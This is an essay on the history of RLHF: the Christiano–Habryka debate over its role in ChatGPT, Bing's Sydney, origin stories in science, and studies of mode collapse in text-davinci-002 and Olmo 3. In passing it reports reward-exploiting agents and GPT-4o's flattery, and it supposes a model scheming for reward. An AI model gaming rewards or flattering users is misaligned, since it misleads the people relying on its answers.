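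Habryka took Sydney as evidence for his side. Sydney had a stronger base model than ChatGPT and, if Gwern was right, was trained with the next best method after RLHF. Habryka called the result "economically unviable" and concluded that RLHF was the reason ChatGPT succeeded as a product and Sydney failed.

Sydney may have been trained with RLHF, however. The New Yorker explicitly reported that Microsoft had used RLHF, with hundreds of workers choosing between pairs of answers. Gwern suspected that Microsoft did this work only after the bad publicity, and that the magazine had confused the order of events. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran the project, mentioned "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models" when announcing an update in March, which fits Gwern's reading but doesn't prove it.

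Unlike ChatGPT, Sydney also searched the web and added what it found to its prompt, so news stories about its strange behavior could influence later conversations. Parakhin said that in long conversations the model sometimes lost track of who had said what, and then continued a user's side of an argument. He also said that Sydney had run for a year in several markets, mainly India and Indonesia, without complaints of this kind, and that its first version used Microsoft's own language model. The behavior users saw in earlier tests may therefore not have come from GPT-4.

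Poor imitation could explain much of the rest. One critic of Habryka's conclusion pointed out that text-davinci-002 and an early 2022 version of LaMDA didn't repeat themselves as Sydney did, although neither had gone through reinforcement learning. Habryka was skeptical but found this plausible. He offered to bet that Sydney's failures would remain substantially worse than ChatGPT's if Microsoft tried to fix them with more supervised training alone.

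"Economically unviable" also proved too harsh, since Microsoft repaired the product and kept it in service. According to Roach, the company limited the number of replies in each session shortly after the launch, then slowly relaxed the limit as it refined the model.

Sydney is evidence against the idea that any kind of imitation training would have been enough. It had a strong base model, a chat format and enormous publicity, but it still didn't behave well. Schulman's several rounds of edited answers are much more demanding than a quick fine-tune before a deadline. But too many things differed at once for Sydney to show what reinforcement learning contributed.

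### Who else was close

Habryka had asked for teams outside Christiano's influence, and few of the obvious candidates qualify. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. DeepMind trained Sparrow with reinforcement learning, but Irving was a senior author of the Sparrow paper. Google's LaMDA is a better example of independent work, though it used only supervised learning. Schulman told Patel that LaMDA and its predecessor, Meena, were very good at chat, but that Google's examples mostly showed the model playing characters for fun. They didn't show it doing practical work such as improving a user's code.

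Böhm and colleagues combined the same techniques in concurrent work on summaries. Researchers outside OpenAI could evidently develop the method, at least once the 2017 paper was public.

Companies copied the method quickly after ChatGPT. Meta released Llama 2, trained with RLHF, in July 2023. But by then OpenAI had published its recipe and shown that people wanted the product, so Meta's speed is weak evidence of how long an independent effort would have taken. Gwern thought even six months was very little time to reproduce the work, because OpenAI and DeepMind had been building experience with it since 2016 or 2017.

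The third premise is probably true, then, but it is a very weak claim. It would hold whether a comparable assistant had appeared a week or five years later, and the length of that delay matters a great deal for assigning blame.

### Whether and when

Another critic argued that Christiano's work had made no difference if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and had done harm by speeding up AI if they wouldn't have. Christiano replied that doing something sooner matters even if it was going to happen, and that most contributions to science and engineering are of this kind. He added that if the work did speed up AI, one still has to weigh that harm against the benefits.

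"Others would have done it" is a claim about whether something would have happened, while "it mattered" can be a claim about when. Let $t_{\text{actual}}$ be the date of some event, and let $t_1, t_2, \dots$ be the dates on which other routes would have led to it if the research had never taken place. Then

$$\text{time gained} = \min(t_1, t_2, \dots) - t_{\text{actual}}$$

The early research sped up each event by however much longer the fastest alternative would have taken, so its effect differs between events. Suppose that without it, other people would have made RLHF work on language models two years later, imitation alone would have produced a comparable assistant six months later, and GPT-4 would have caught the public's attention four months later. Someone studying the history of the method and someone studying the investment boom could then disagree sharply about the research's importance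 and both be right.

OpenAI spent about six months tuning GPT-4 with human feedback before releasing it, three and a half months after ChatGPT. Without the earlier research, GPT-4 might also have been released later, or might have behaved more like Sydney, so the short gap between the two releases may not limit the last of these effects.

Christiano made a similar argument about timing in October 2023, when Patel introduced him as the inventor of RLHF. He called the method very simple and a natural thing to try, and said that his contribution "was mostly a case of acceleration". He thought ChatGPT's publicity had probably done more harm than good, but he wasn't sure, because it had also led governments to start preparing. He also doubted that speeding up or slowing down AI development would change its timing by the same amount in the long run. He guessed that if development were delayed by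 a year at that point, researchers would later make up half to two-thirds of that year by making the easy improvements faster.

The distinction between whether and when also answers part of Habryka's complaint about consistency. Christiano argued that his team had worked on RLHF before it was commercially important, and that companies would have adopted it once it was. In that case, safety researchers could get a head start on the next problems without advancing products by much. This argument holds only if the head start had mostly disappeared by the time companies needed the method. Lowe's team took its method directly from the summarization work, which suggests that some of the head start reached products. Before ChatGPT came out, Christiano himself had counted it as a success that developers were adopting RLHF faster than they otherwise would have, and any adoption fast enough to benefit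 safety would also have helped commerce to some degree.

The safety benefits also came later than Christiano had hoped. Most of the follow-up methods didn't work well on models of GPT-3's generation. To become interesting, techniques such as debate needed models roughly a hundred times larger than he had expected. He considered this the most compelling argument against the value of his early work, since researchers could have waited for companies to develop RLHF and spent the time on something better suited to small models.

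### Later judgments

In a conversation among Anthropic's founders published in December 2024, Amodei said that "the whole reason" for scaling up language models at OpenAI was that the existing ones weren't smart enough for RLHF. That claim could matter more to the dispute than anything about ChatGPT's training. Chris Olah added that the safety team had also wanted to forecast AI trends so that people would take its concerns seriously.

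If Amodei is right, RLHF research may have contributed to GPT-3, even if reinforcement learning added little to ChatGPT. Christiano had already written in 2023 that the strongest argument for harm was that people motivated by safety had helped train language models, and that RLHF was a lesser concern. But "the whole reason" can't be the full explanation; another participant in the 2023 debate noted that ordinary language researchers at Google had introduced transformers, and that Radford's work on pretraining had nothing to do with alignment. A reader of Amodei's remarks feared that safety researchers who build tests of AI abilities may now be helping companies improve those abilities.

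Lambert argues that RLHF led companies to invest in reinforcement learning for language models, an effect that had become easier to see by 2026. If he is right, Christiano's early 2023 estimate of a few days probably leaves out much of RLHF's influence.

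## How the origin story shapes beliefs about why methods work

Christiano and Habryka disagreed about what RLHF had added to ChatGPT, and neither could run the experiment that would have settled it. Researchers in this position often reason from a method's origins. For example, RLHF came out of reinforcement learning, which produces agents that pursue a score, so they might expect a chat model trained with RLHF to behave somewhat like such an agent. That may be true, but it is an inference from the method's history and needs to be tested on the model.

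An origin story, such as the standard one about RLHF, is a short account of where a method came from that people repeat to explain what the method is. It can be accurate as history without explaining why the method works. That requires a causal explanation, which identifies the ingredient that produces an effect and which researchers can test by removing that ingredient. An origin story also differs from a full history, which covers failed attempts and other lines of work and which new documents can overturn. A citation habit is different again, because people name the same paper whenever a topic comes up, whether or not that paper influenced the work.

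The hypothesis is that researchers infer what a method does from accounts of its origin. If so, two people who have the same evidence about how a model was trained and how it behaves, but have heard different accounts of the method's origin, will form different beliefs about what the method does. For example, someone who thinks RLHF came from game-playing agents may expect a model that schemes to get a higher reward, while someone who thinks it came from search ranking may expect a model that is good at picking the better of two texts.

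### How scientists tell their past

Historians have long warned about this kind of story. In *The Whig Interpretation of History* (1931), Herbert Butterfield criticized historians who described the past as steady progress toward the present and divided people into those who helped progress and those who resisted it. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Thomas Kuhn argued that science textbooks do something similar by mentioning only the earlier work that is easy to read as a contribution to today's problems. Earlier scientists then seem to have been working on those same problems, and knowledge seems to have accumulated steadily.

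The standard story fits Kuhn's description well. In 2016, Jaques and colleagues added their penalty for drifting from the pretrained model to generate better melodies. Accounts of RLHF that mention them at all usually present the penalty as a step toward chat assistants.

An older example comes from neural network research. According to the official history, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that simple networks called perceptrons had severe limits, and research on neural networks stopped. In a 1996 article, the sociologist Mikel Olazaran argued that the proofs left room for interpretation, and that the view that they were fatal to neural networks became official as the rival approach, symbolic AI, gained funding and institutions. Researchers rewrote the history when neural networks revived in the 1980s.

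Olazaran's case is the closest parallel to the hypothesis, because the official history included a belief about what a method could do. But on his account, symbolic AI's success shaped that history at least as much as the history shaped anyone's beliefs.

### The lawyer who kept leaving

The best-documented case for testing the hypothesis is text-davinci-002, the OpenAI model trained to imitate highly rated outputs. In 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus published a set of observations called "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF". Mode collapse is a severe loss of variety in which a model keeps producing the same few outputs even though many others would be just as good.

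In *Mysteries of mode collapse*, janus describes asking the model "are bugs real?" many times. It nearly always answered that there was no one answer, and it often gave its next token a probability above 99%. When janus asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100, the original GPT-3 spread its choices fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42. The newer model strongly favored 97, and it favored some outcomes even when the prompt described the roll of a fair die.

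The strangest examples were stories told by a lawyer whom Google's chatbot LaMDA had supposedly hired. In version after version, the lawyer left almost as soon as the story began.

Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choices more random, barely changed the answers at 1.4 and made them incoherent at 1.9. When janus rewrote part of an answer and let the model continue, the model usually returned to the same conclusion, that each person must decide whether to believe in bugs. janus called such endpoints attractors.

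janus's first explanation was that the model had learned a pattern in its fine-tuning examples too well, probably a habit of answering controversial questions diplomatically. The lawyer stories seemed to rule this out, because OpenAI was unlikely to have trained on anything like them. janus concluded that RLHF had changed how the model behaved far outside its training data, and wrote that its behavior resembled a goal-directed agent more than a simulator of possible texts.

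Then several people told janus that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. janus removed RLHF from the title, put a correction at the top, and left the rest of the text alone, asking readers to substitute "mystery method" for "RLHF" where it described that model's training. The correction came out before OpenAI released text-davinci-003 at the end of November 2022.

janus could not remember how the assumption had become unquestioned. For months, janus had discussed the model's odd behavior "due to RLHF" with dozens of people, and none of them had objected. The correction also explains why the idea was attractive. RLHF was "a likely and potentially satisfying explanation", because reinforcement learning rewards a model for finding good outcomes, while ordinary text prediction rewards it for spreading its probabilities as widely as the data warrant.

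### What FeedME was

OpenAI had said in a side note to its January 2022 announcement of InstructGPT that the models it offered to customers used a "similar but slightly different training method", which it would describe later. janus found the note only while writing the correction.

OpenAI eventually called this method FeedME in its model index. It was supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that labelers had rated 7 out of 7 for overall quality. OpenAI listed text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 as FeedME models, so both had gone through RLHF only in the broad sense.

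Imitating highly rated outputs can reduce variety without any reinforcement learning. Suppose a model writes response $y$ with probability $\rho(y)$, and labelers give that response a top rating with probability $q(y)$. If developers fine-tune the model on its own top-rated outputs until it matches them perfectly, the new probabilities are

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\rho(y)\,q(y)}{\sum_{y'} \rho(y')\,q(y')}$$

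Suppose a model writes A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, and labelers give A top marks half the time and B only 5% of the time. A new model trained only on the top-rated answers then writes A about 94% of the time, because each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times its chance of a top rating. The formula for the best policy under a penalty for drifting from the original model has the same form, with the exponentiated reward in place of the chance of a top rating. Two procedures with different origins can therefore have much the same target.

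The outputs used in FeedME did not all come from the model being trained. Leike said they came from a mix of earlier models, with probably very few from base models. If some of those earlier models had been trained with RLHF, text-davinci-002 could have picked up its habits from their outputs. RLHF may therefore have influenced the model indirectly, even though the correction established that OpenAI had not applied it directly.

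### The follow-up test

Researchers at Conjecture, the company where janus had done the original work, later compared the base model code-davinci-002 with the two models OpenAI had built from it, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. Of these, text-davinci-003 had gone through PPO. janus had used the older GPT-3 for comparison, so some of the differences janus reported could have come from the change of base model.

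They measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many options and low when it concentrates on a few:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

A model that picks evenly among the 101 whole numbers from 0 to 100 has an entropy of about 6.7 bits. If it picks 97 half the time and picks evenly among the rest otherwise, the entropy falls to about 4.3 bits.

The preference for 97 did not appear in text-davinci-003. Across four prompts for random numbers, the researchers found that the base model did not consistently have the highest entropy. They also gave the start of the lawyer story to the original GPT-3, which had no instruction training. Someone left in six of its first ten continuations, and most of the others became repetitive. Those continuations used a low temperature, which itself reduces variety, but the result still weakens the example that had led janus to abandon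 the first explanation.

The researchers said they knew of no strong argument that RLHF causes more mode collapse than other fine-tuning. They pointed out that RLHF's penalty for drifting from the original model limits how much the model's entropy can change, while ordinary fine-tuning has no such limit.

One critic replied that anyone who had asked these models for poetry could see the problem. text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT kept writing cheerful rhyming verse even when told not to, while text-davinci-002 changed form easily. The critic suspected that next-token entropy was the wrong thing to measure. Christiano had described a model, trained too hard to sound positive, whose stories all ended in wedding parties. Such a model could have many likely next words at every step and still end every story with a wedding, so its next-token entropy would look normal.

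*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* later supported this distinction. It separates variety in a model's next-token predictions from variety in its complete outputs, and finds that supervised and reward-based training affect the two differently. Conjecture's test had examined only variety in next-token predictions, on a handful of prompts.

### What reduces variety

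In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) described janus's post as speculation and ran a controlled comparison to measure what each stage of training does. They used models built on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA for summarising text and following instructions. For each of 500 prompts, they drew 16 outputs and measured how much these differed in wording, meaning and logic. Compared with supervised fine-tuning alone, training with PPO against a reward model substantially reduced variety but produced models that coped better with unfamiliar inputs.

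janus had therefore been wrong about how OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 and at least partly right about RLHF. But the comparison doesn't show which part of RLHF is responsible, and researchers have since proposed different culprits.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, blame the human comparisons. People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, so labelers may prefer the more typical of two equally good answers. To test this, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had judged equally correct. The raters tended to call an answer more helpful if a base model gave it a higher probability.

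They represent this bias by adding a term to the reward, $\alpha \log \rho(y|x)$, where $\rho$ is the base model's probability and $\alpha$ is the strength of the preference for typical text. Putting this reward into the formula for the best penalized policy gives

$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \rho(y|x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose two jokes are equally good, and the base model produces one 60% of the time and the other 40%. Without the bias, the best policy keeps those proportions. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent is 6, and the first joke's share rises to about 92%. The effect would remain even if the reward model predicted labelers' choices perfectly.

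This is a good argument that the data matter, but the algorithm matters too. The exponent depends on $\beta$ as well as $\alpha$, so a weaker penalty makes the same bias more damaging. A base model's probabilities may also reflect real qualities, such as clarity, that a rating for correctness doesn't measure. If so, labelers were not simply being conservative.

Zhang and colleagues also found that much of the variety is still recoverable. They asked for five jokes about coffee, each with its probability, instead of one. In creative writing, such prompts increased variety by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1.

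*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) returns to reinforcement learning as the cause of collapse, arguing that collapse arises naturally from maximizing the average reward of finished outputs. If a model gives one correct answer three times as often as another, training reinforces the common answer three times as often, and the gap widens even though both answers earn the same reward.

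The most detailed evidence comes from Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* They studied Olmo 3, a family of open models whose makers released a copy from every stage of training. The table shows how much of the base model's variety in meaning each stage removed or restored, averaged over 15 tasks.

| Version of Olmo 3 | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
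|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 points | −4 points | +4 points | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 points | −23 points | −5 points | 34% |
| RL-Zero | None | None | −7 points | 93% |

Think lost most of its variety while learning to imitate reasoning written by only two other models. Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think model and recovered some variety when it trained on answers from more sources, then lost much of it again during DPO. Reinforcement learning had little effect on variety on average in either model, although on one set of arithmetic problems it reduced Instruct's variety by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's.

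The last row doesn't show that RLHF is harmless. Olmo's reinforcement learning used verifiable rewards and had no penalty for drifting, so none of these models went through RLHF in the narrow sense. RL-Zero also improved less than Think. It solved 50% to 61% of the arithmetic problems, compared with 93% for Think, and its stories were no better than the base model's.

Some variety is lost only because models make fewer mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, more than 80% of the loss remained on a test of following formatting instructions, but less than 10% on one of the two programming tests. As with text-davinci-002, some of Think's narrowness may come indirectly from reinforcement learning, because one of the two models it imitated was DeepSeek-R1.

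Even supervised fine-tuning has no fixed effect on how varied a model's outputs are. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that models can be less or more varied than the texts they are supposed to match, and that fine-tuning can correct the mismatch in either direction. The effect depends on the model and the data, so a method's name or ancestry isn't enough to predict it.

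### Was it the story or the secrecy?

The mistaken belief that text-davinci-002 was trained with RLHF has a simpler explanation than the origin story. OpenAI had not clearly said how it trained the model, and it sold models under the name InstructGPT, which the InstructGPT paper had used for models trained with RLHF. A careful reader with no interest in the Atari experiments could have made the same mistake.

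| | If missing information caused the error | If the origin story caused it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before OpenAI explained the training | People follow the best documents they have | People overlook evidence that doesn't fit the story | The documents pointed to RLHF, and almost nobody noticed the side note |
| After OpenAI explained it | The error disappears | People go on blaming RLHF | janus corrected the post, but others went on blaming RLHF |
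| When the training is already known | People look for tests of each ingredient | People still explain behavior by ancestry | Both happened |

Missing information better explains the first row. The side note was vague and easy to miss, and a company's name for its product is reasonable evidence of what the product is.

The second row supports the origin story less than it appears to. In early 2023, after the correction, *Conditioning Predictive Models* called mode collapse in models tuned with reinforcement learning "pretty well-understood" and apparently cited janus for it. Nearly three years after the correction, *Verbalized Sampling* still cited janus among its sources for the claim that methods like RLHF can cause mode collapse. The online essay *Generative AI mode collapse* opens by calling the problem a side effect of "preference-learning approaches like RLHF". But it later mentions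 instruction tuning and suggests that other models pick up the problem by imitating text from ChatGPT.

But the general claim that RLHF reduces variety had other support. The corrected post also mentions the wedding parties and an over-optimized summarizing model that wrote everything in one misspelled template. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites several measurements of reduced variety after fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, and Kirk and colleagues soon added a controlled one. People who kept believing the claim therefore had evidence for it, and may have cited janus only out of habit.

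The third row has the best evidence for the hypothesis. *Creativity Has Left the Chat* (2024) attributes repetitive outputs from Llama 2 to "a common problem in reinforcement learning", in which an agent settles on a limited set of behaviors and fails to explore better ones. *Conditioning Predictive Models* similarly describes a model that finds a successful policy and gets stuck. Llama 2 did go through RLHF, so the explanation isn't based on a mistake about its training. But it applies a known weakness of game-playing agents to a language model that had also gone through supervised fine-tuning. The explanation may be correct, but it is plausible largely because RLHF resembles the reinforcement learning used to train those agents.

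A third explanation for the mistake is that people simplified a theoretical result. Korbak and colleagues described a distribution collapse that gives a mathematical basis to the belief that reinforcement learning destroys variety. But their result applies to training without a penalty for drifting from the original model, and InstructGPT was trained with one.

Missing information thus better explains the false belief about text-davinci-002. The origin story, or at least the reputation of reinforcement learning, helps explain why dozens of people found the belief satisfying enough not to question it. One case can't cleanly separate these influences, but an experiment could. Researchers would all receive the same outputs and the same complete description of the training, but half would be told that the method descends from robot control and half that it descends from search ranking. Both groups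 would then predict how the model will behave in new situations.

### Assumptions that came with the tools

A method's actual origins can also mislead people, whatever story they tell about them. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) argues that RLHF inherited assumptions as well as mathematics from several older fields, and that some of those assumptions fail for language.

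One assumption, from control theory, is that a problem of maximizing reward has an optimal solution. Engineers who want a machine to complete a task with as little energy as possible can say exactly what success means. Reinforcement learning took over the Bellman equation from this work:

$$V(s) = \max_a \left[\, r(s,a) + \gamma\, V(s') \,\right]$$

The value of a situation $s$ is the reward for the best available action $a$ plus the value of the next situation $s'$, discounted by a factor $\gamma$. If the rewards and the rules of the environment stay fixed, algorithms based on this equation can provably find the best behavior.

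Little of this machinery matters in RLHF, where an answer usually gets one score and no further steps follow. The larger problem is what the score means. Lambert's *The Nature of Preferences* gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, one from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one from GPT-4o. Readers can prefer either poem, but there is no perfect version for training to approach.

For any fixed reward model and penalty, an optimal policy still exists, and a formula gives it exactly. But reaching that optimum doesn't necessarily count as success the way it does in Pong, where the goal is the highest possible score. People often dislike the text that a reward model scores highest, as Stiennon and colleagues found with their summaries.

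The other assumption comes from economics and holds that a single stable number can represent a person's preferences. In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that this is possible if the preferences meet certain conditions. For example, someone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert says that essentially none of the conditions hold for the people who label outputs. Their preferences drift as they work, depend on how the choice is presented, and involve several qualities at once.

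Combining different people's preferences makes this worse. Suppose three labelers rank three answers as follows:

| Labeler | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Two of three labelers prefer answer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when all three answers get the same score, so the reward model predicts 50% for every pair, although each pair has a two-to-one majority. Each labeler is consistent, and the cycle appears only when the reward model combines their preferences as if they came from one person.

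Lambert and colleagues show that these assumptions are present, but that doesn't establish how much harm they do. As a statistical tool, the Bradley-Terry model can be useful even if nobody has a stable score in mind for each answer. Ouyang and colleagues' reward model predicted about 70% of labelers' choices, which was enough to improve InstructGPT. Circular rankings like this one may be rare when one answer is clearly better and common when people disagree about values.

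Their own history also has some features of an origin story. It begins with *The Port-Royal Logic*, a French textbook of 1662 that advised weighing good and bad outcomes by their probability, and continues through Jeremy Bentham's attempt to put all pleasures and pains on one scale. They say some links in their timeline are conceptual. Researchers at OpenAI didn't need to have read Bentham to train a reward model, and they could have assumed a single score simply because PPO requires one.

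Lambert and colleagues also say that papers on RLHF rarely discuss inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from how someone behaves, even though this is close to learning a reward from what someone prefers. They think the omission mainly reflects the engineering route by which a stable version of RLHF emerged. If so, that route affected which ideas researchers considered relevant.

### What researchers believe, and why

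In the abstract of the April 2025 version of the RLHF textbook, Lambert calls the method an important "technical and storytelling tool" for deploying new AI systems. The abstract doesn't explain the phrase, but "human feedback" suggests a reassuring story in which people teach a machine what they want. The 2026 lecture says the motivation for RLHF, aligning models with human preferences, has drifted from the practice of making models effective. People outside the companies can't check whether a finished model reflects the instructions labelers received, so they often have only the motivation to rely on.

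Lambert's recollections are also some evidence about what researchers believed, and they don't fit a simple version of the hypothesis. Besides the doubts in 2023 about whether companies needed RLHF at all, Lambert recalls a belief that later training affects only style, and describes it as a mistake the whole field had to overcome. If people had inferred what RLHF does from the standard story, they would have overrated it. Many underrated it instead, partly because they could build impressive chatbots cheaply without it, and that experience influenced them more than the story did.

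This is one participant's memory, so it can't show how common any belief was. The best-known surveys of AI researchers cover when they expect machines to match human abilities and how dangerous that might be. They don't measure whether a method's origin story changes what researchers think the method does. For now, the hypothesis rests on individual cases such as text-davinci-002.

### In defense of simple histories

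A student can learn a good deal about InstructGPT from the four papers of the standard story. Each paper introduces a few new parts, and their order makes the final method easier to remember than a list would. A complete history would have to cover work on melodies, search engines and hill-climbing cars before the student knew why any of it mattered. Kuhn thought that scientists' neglect of their history probably served a purpose, since a textbook has to train people to do current work.

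Simple histories also assign credit, if only roughly, and help people coordinate. Once researchers had a name for RLHF and a few papers that everyone had read, a laboratory could describe its training in a sentence and others could try to reproduce it. Critics benefited too, because they could list open problems with a method that everyone recognized.

A method's origins can even be a good source of predictions. Reinforcement learning agents in games had long exploited badly chosen rewards, and people who remembered this expected language models to do the same. The copied summaries and GPT-4o's flattery confirmed their expectation. janus's guess about RLHF and variety also held up fairly well when Kirk and colleagues tested it. Guesses based on a method's origins take little effort and help researchers decide where to look first.

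The guess can do harm when someone acts on it without testing it. A developer who believes that reinforcement learning makes assistants repetitive might replace PPO with DPO, or drop preference training and imitate the answers of a good existing model. In Olmo 3, either step could reduce variety far more than reinforcement learning did.
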